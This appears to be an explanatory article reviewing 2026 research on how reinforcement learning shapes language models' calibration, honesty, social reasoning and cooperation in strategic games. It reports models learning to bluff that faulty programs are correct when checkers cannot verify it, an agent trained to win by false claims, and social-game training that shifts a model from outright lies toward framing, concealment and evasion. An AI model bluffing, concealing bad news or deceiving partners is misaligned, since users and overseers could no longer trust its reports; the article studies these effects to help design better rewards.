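where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the chance that the answer is right, and is then *p*². The model therefore does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns −0.4 on average and saying "30%" earns 0.09. Under the ordinary reward, both earn 0.3.

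The researchers trained one copy of a small model on questions that require combining several facts, and another on mathematics. In the table, the confidence gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Confidence gap, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Confidence gap, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
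| Factual questions | None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| | Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

After ordinary RLVR, the first model's calibration figures on the trained task match what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. It was right 63% of the time, which leaves a gap of 37 points between confidence and accuracy. The gap shrank only because the model was right more often. On other tasks, where its accuracy barely changed, the gap grew.

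The base model was already badly overconfident, so RLVR did little damage to its calibration. The larger failure is that RLVR didn't reward better calibration. Prompting was a poor substitute for a better reward. When Damani and colleagues had the first RLVR model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the gap fell only from 37 points to 34.

### When does a checker teach a model to bluff?

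Training can also reward a claim that nobody has verified. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm "correct", because tests can only reveal errors. If the reward is based on tests, the model therefore gets it for answering "correct" about any faulty program whose error the tests miss, even when the model is bluffing.

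Let *b* be the reward for the bluff, *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the model's chance of finding an input that works. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so the prediction for a model trained with GRPO is that honesty survives if

*pr*/*b* > 1

Suppose a bluff earns 1 point and the model's honest attempts succeed 70% of the time. If a confirmed bug earns 1.2 points, an honest attempt averages 0.84 points and the model should learn to bluff. If a confirmed bug earns 1.6 points, an honest attempt averages 1.12 points and the model should stay honest.

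Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven setups with small models, measuring *p* before training. Two setups used programs, four used logic puzzles, and one used school mathematics. In the logic puzzles, the bluff is to claim, without a valid proof, that a statement follows from given facts. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up answering honestly in at most 20% of cases. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six of the setups, they also found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

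When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's honest attempts could improve before they died out, which is the race in the title. In a control condition, honest attempts earned random rewards with the same average as at the start of training. All nine of these runs collapsed when the ratio was below 1, while five of nine matching runs with a real checker stayed honest. In one set of puzzles, the checker helped raise the model's success rate from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio from 0.95 to above 1. For a harder set, the researchers recorded a forecast in advance that each run with a checker had a 4 to 13% chance of winning the race, and none of the three did.

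Raising the reward for honesty doesn't always help. At a ratio of 2, both program-checking models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. One model trained only on faulty programs called every correct program buggy within 30 steps. So training on one kind of case can quickly change behavior on another, as would have to happen for mathematics training to reduce cooperation. But here both kinds of case had the same question and the same two possible answers.

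The bluffing models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a puzzle-solving model's internal activity. In the collapsed models, that classifier still ranked a true statement above a false one 92 to 99% of the time. Bluffing is a loss of adaptive behavior, since a user who asks whether a program works needs to hear about any bugs.

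The researchers deliberately rewarded the bluff, so their experiments show what happens on faulty programs that tests miss, but not how common these programs are. The largest model had only 3.8 billion parameters, and each program-checking setting had a single run. Still, developers can check whether the inequality holds before training. It also implies that no reward for passing could keep a model honest if *p* were zero, as it would be with a faulty test like the one in Vaid's experiment, which correct code always failed.

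The school mathematics setup applies the same rule to penalties for wrong answers, with "I don't know" as the safe claim that nobody checks. The model solved about 70% of the problems, so answering and declining have the same expected score at a penalty of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but learned to decline nearly everything at about 9, including problems it could solve, so a harsh enough penalty for errors also destroys a useful habit.

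### Keeping track of what others know

An agent that deals with others needs to know what they have and haven't seen. Psychologists test this in children with stories. In one, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. When he returns, he should look in the blue cupboard. If he had seen her move it, he should look in the green one.

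In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 192 versions of such stories to 17 models. Some versions ended with what the character "thinks" and others with where the character "goes". The table shows how often three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 answered correctly when they had been trained only to predict text.

| Parameters | Didn't see the move, "goes" | Didn't see the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
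|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The word "thinks" made all three models more likely to predict a mistaken belief, even when the character had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people mostly write "thinks" when a belief may be wrong. If so, the models had learned a heuristic that works in ordinary text but fails in these stories.

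Later training improved results overall, but unevenly. Instruction training made the models somewhat less dependent on the word, while reasoning training made them more dependent on it. In OLMo 2, SFT and direct preference optimization produced most of the gains on mistaken beliefs, and later training made the largest version worse at stories in which the character saw the move. Misjudging what a partner has seen would handicap an agent, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't trace any such loss to RLVR. They also scored only which place the model rated more likely, without letting it reason first, so the reasoning models couldn't use their main skill.

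### Becoming less like people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with more than 208,000 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to the responses people gave. Nearly every post-trained model predicted these responses less well than its base model. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations after instruction training and 0.14 after reasoning training, both below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. For instruction training, the drop grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

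Reasoning training did only slightly more harm than instruction training, so most of the harm can't be specific to RLVR. Training also doesn't have to cause this harm. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicted people better than its starting model did, even in experiments it hadn't trained on.

The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers replaces human heuristics and biases. That is an improvement for someone who wants a problem solved, but a loss for someone who wants to simulate people, for example to let psychiatrists practice on artificial patients. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a drift in writing style from ordinary human text toward a recognizable assistant manner. This is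 also a departure from human habit, but not an obvious handicap.

The strongest case for a harmful loss of human likeness comes from strategic games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their "aligned" versions predicted people's decisions. The aligned versions had typically gone through SFT and then RLHF or direct preference optimization. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted better, and leaves out pairs in which neither predicted well or either gave unusable answers.

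| Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models were better at predicting people's choices in one-shot games, partly because their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which people roughly followed. They were worse once people began to respond to what the other side had done. Shapira and colleagues think that human raters reward fair and agreeable responses, and that this makes the model worse at predicting bluffing and retaliation.

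This could be the loss of a useful ability, because an agent in a long negotiation has to anticipate retaliation whether or not it endorses it. Base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked what a human would do, so the models weren't simply reporting what they themselves would do. But each prediction came directly from the model's probabilities for the next word, so an aligned model that reasoned about its partner first might do better.

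## Can reasoning agents be led to cooperate where it pays?

When an agent's default doesn't suit its surroundings, researchers have tried changing the surroundings, retraining the agent and giving it different instructions. With each approach, it also matters whether the agent still protects itself when a partner defects.

### Changing the rules of the game

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas in every combination of players. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. When they played a game only once, the newer models almost always defected, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning switched on or off. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game. Switching off reasoning therefore doesn't reliably restore the cooperation that Li and Shirado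 saw in earlier models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models wrote.

They then changed the games in ways that can make cooperation benefit even selfish players. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

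The simplest change was to have players meet the same partner repeatedly. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, well above the 50% needed for the threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. In the reputation version, players met a new partner each round and saw what that partner had done recently. A fuller record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, which can help players tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

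With mediation, a player can delegate their choice to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and refusing earns at most 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

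A contract changes the payoffs through transfers between the players. If anyone who defects on a cooperator must give them 2 points, the defector ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Whatever the partner does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

The models themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, voted on them, and could still refuse the winning proposal. In the table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the average if everyone cooperates.

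| Change to the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% |

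Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these changes can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that the record is long enough and further rounds are likely enough in the cases where those conditions matter. The differences in results therefore come from how the models played. Contracts did best, but they need someone to enforce the payments, and mediation needs a mediator everyone trusts, whereas repetition needs neither.

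Reputation did worst, and giving the models more information made it worse still. A reputation system needs agents to punish defection and reward cooperation. The models did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100% of the time on partners that had just defected. But they failed to reward cooperation, and were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer with no record.

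Reasoning made little difference to how well the other changes worked. Under repetition, Gemini 3 Flash reached 63% with reasoning and 65% without it. Under mediation, it reached 87% with reasoning and 85% without it. GPT-4o reached only 24% under mediation. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

To test whether cooperation would survive competition, the researchers simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six models, and models that earned more became more common. Average payoffs rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 2% in the unchanged games. This is good evidence that selfish models don't take over when one of those three mechanisms is in place. However, the test covered only six models, and a model trained specifically to exploit the others might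 do better.

Contracts can also create a new way to lose, so an agent that can sign them has to be able to recognize a bad one. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that players get when nobody contributes. Its results varied so much between runs that it probably got less than 0.5 points in one of them, and 0.5 is the least a player can get without making payments.

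### Adding steadfast cooperators

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) changed who else was playing instead of changing the rules. It put five copies of a small open model in each group and had every pair play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In some groups, two of the five had instructions to cooperate by default, punish defection mildly and briefly, and not exploit the final rounds. The first column of figures shows how much this changed cooperation among the other three, in percentage points.

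The other two columns come from separate matches against programmed opponents. They show how much more each model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much less it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Effect of steadfast cooperators | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14.2 | +53 | 93 |
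| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +11.8 | +33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.9 | +2 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −11.5 | −12 | −28 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | −8.9 | +7 | 14 |

On average, steadfast cooperators raised cooperation by 9 points among the reasoning models and lowered it by 10 among the instruction-tuned ones. But whether a model reciprocates seems to matter more than whether it reasons. Olmo reasons but hardly reacts to its partners, and it gained almost nothing from more cooperative ones. This pattern comes from only five models and needs further testing.

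The 9-point rise also doesn't show that cooperation spread through the group. Each ordinary member played half of its matches against steadfast cooperators. If its cooperation rate rose by 18 points in those matches and stayed the same in the others, its average would still rise by 9.

The steadfast cooperators cooperated 4 to 24 points less in mixed groups than in groups of only their own kind, so they responded to defection.

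Self-defense is harder to define against an extortionist, which cooperates just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. The harshest one in these tests cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation, 54% of the time after it has exploited its partner, and never after the partner defects. In a long match against it, a player who always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round, while the extortionist gets 3.7. A player who always defects gets 1. Jung and colleagues criticize instruction-tuned models for "passive compliance", but complying scores higher than defecting against this opponent. Refusing to comply helps only if it makes the extortionist change its strategy, and the strategies of these programs are fixed.

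Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem with generous opponents. Its reasoning often covered only a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting looks better whatever *p* is. But over repeated rounds against the most generous program, always cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns about 2.2.

Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 to 80 points, and Qwen still stopped cooperating after being exploited. This is the best result for any of the simple remedies, because it made the model more selective as well as more cooperative. The reminder did not help Llama.

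### Training with partners that learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model the same short-sighted calculation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families to earn as much as possible against copies of themselves. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games, though all had started out partly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

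This happens because each update treats the partner's current behavior as fixed and ignores how one agent's defection changes what the other will learn. Suppose the partner cooperates 60% of the time whatever the agent does. The agent scores higher in games where it happens to defect more, so training makes defection more likely. The partner's training does the same, and both agents move toward mutual defection. If the partner already retaliated reliably, defecting would lower the agent's score within the same game, and the agent could learn to cooperate. But a partner at the start of training may not retaliate reliably.

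Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which other researchers had developed for small networks. Ordinary training reinforces a choice in proportion to its advantage, or how much better than average it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage + *β* × partner's advantage × own recent advantages

where *β* sets the strength of the extra term and the last factor adds up the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, giving recent ones more weight. Suppose a favor costs the agent 1 point and gains the partner 3, and *β* is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to +2, the favor scores −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = +2, and training reinforces it. If they add up to −2, it scores −4, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help partners when things have been going well and to withhold help when they haven't, which amounts to reciprocity.

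In each round of the hardest of the three games, two players split ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player has only half of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before the split. They do best over time by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them all. The table shows average points per round for three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B.

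| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy agent) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the combined reward produces excellent partners that a greedy agent can easily exploit. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation but almost eliminates this weakness. Its agents still took more than their share from the unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

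In a much harsher test, the researchers trained new agents specifically to beat a fixed opponent. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to make false claims, such as that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted them and gave up coins. The agent trained against an opponent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment found no way to cheat and learned to cooperate.

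The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs on an Olmo model, which used the same settings, broke down. Training also requires knowing the partner's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, achieved cooperation without that requirement, though with small networks rather than language models. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. The partner was another learning agent in half the games and a simple program with randomly chosen habits in the rest. The agents weren't told which kind they faced, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

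This mixture led to stable cooperation. When the researchers removed the programs, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues traced the effect in stages. An agent trained with varied partners learned to adapt within a game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting this adaptation. When two such extortionists trained together, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

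These agents can defend themselves against a simple defector because they learn to find the best reply to it. But because they adapt, they are also vulnerable to a clever extortionist, and cooperation emerged only because both sides could extort each other. An agent trained this way might do worse against a partner that never adapts.

### Rewarding wins in social games

A game's rules can also supply the automatic reward for RLVR. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two similar games. In each, a hidden minority tries to avoid detection while the majority talks and votes to find it. After SFT on moves by winning players, the model learned from wins and losses against Gemma-3-27B. The table shows its win rates, including in three games it hadn't trained on and against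 an opponent it hadn't played before. The last three rows cover all six games.

| Test | Untrained | After SFT | 180 RLVR steps | 240 RLVR steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, Gemma | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| New games, Gemma | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Majority side, new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side, Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden side, new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

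The majority side learned to work as a team. In Werewolves, the player who can secretly inspect others shared the results in 63% of cases after 180 steps, up from 35% after SFT. Villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%. In the new games, the share of majority votes that landed on a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. These votes defend the group against the players trying to cheat it, and this behavior carried over to the new opponent.

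The hidden side's win rate against Gemma rose by more than 20 points during RLVR but didn't change against the new opponent, so the model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular.

Longer training also made the model's speech formulaic. The share of speeches that copied earlier ones almost word for word rose from 19% after SFT to 52% at 120 steps, as players echoed teammates to coordinate votes or opponents to blend in. Copying later declined, but stock phrases such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name became more common. By 240 steps, the model was better at its training games but worse at the new ones.

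The gain in the new games is also smaller than it appears in the table. He and colleagues chose the 180-step version because it did best in those games. When they repeated the training, the model won only 38.1% of the new games after 180 steps. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%, about 6 points above SFT.

These results do not show that training cures free-riding, because teammates win or lose together and no player gains by letting the others down. In a wider tournament, the trained models did not improve significantly in simple games where players choose at the same time, the class that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

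The training also changed how the model deceives. Hidden players told fewer outright lies but framed innocent players more often, which is harder to disprove. In a separate test, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed between SFT and step 240, but outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%.

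### Telling a model to keep to ordinary norms

Developers can also describe in writing how they want a model to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models. In a summary, Anthropic writes that the central aim of the ethics section is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that shows judgment under moral uncertainty. Developers still face the hard question of whether a model should follow its own reasoning when that reasoning favors breaking an ordinary norm, such as keeping an agreement.

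The case for the norm is partly arithmetic. Suppose an agent gains 2 points by breaking an agreement when the case is a real exception and loses 10 when it isn't. Acting on its reasoning is then worthwhile only if at least 83% of the exceptions it identifies are real. If the agent judges 95% of cases correctly and one case in a hundred is a real exception, then in 100 cases it will identify about one real exception and about five false ones. It will therefore be right only 16% of the times it disagrees with the norm.

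But if half of all cases are real exceptions, the same reasoning is right 95% of the time when it recommends making an exception. With these payoffs, an agent should trust its reasoning once real exceptions make up more than about a fifth of cases.

An agent has more reason to follow a rule of keeping to the norm when it faces opponents, because they can supply a faulty argument for breaking it. One agent, for example, convinced GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock. Such a rule could also earn trust. In the envelope game of Hoffman and colleagues, players do well by letting others see that they don't calculate the gain from betrayal, and a published commitment might help a model in a similar way. It would work only if the model kept to it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

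The main argument against the rule is that real exceptions could be much more common for AI agents than for the people among whom ordinary norms developed. If a model can't act on its reasoning, it has no way to correct a norm that fits badly.

A rule to always cooperate would also leave a model defenseless, but ordinary norms are rarely that strict. Most people don't feel bound by an agreement once the other side has broken it. A developer could write that condition into the rule, so that the model keeps an agreement only as long as its partner does. Checking whether the partner has kept its word takes far less reasoning than working out whether betrayal would be beneficial, and leaves less room for a clever argument in favor of betrayal.
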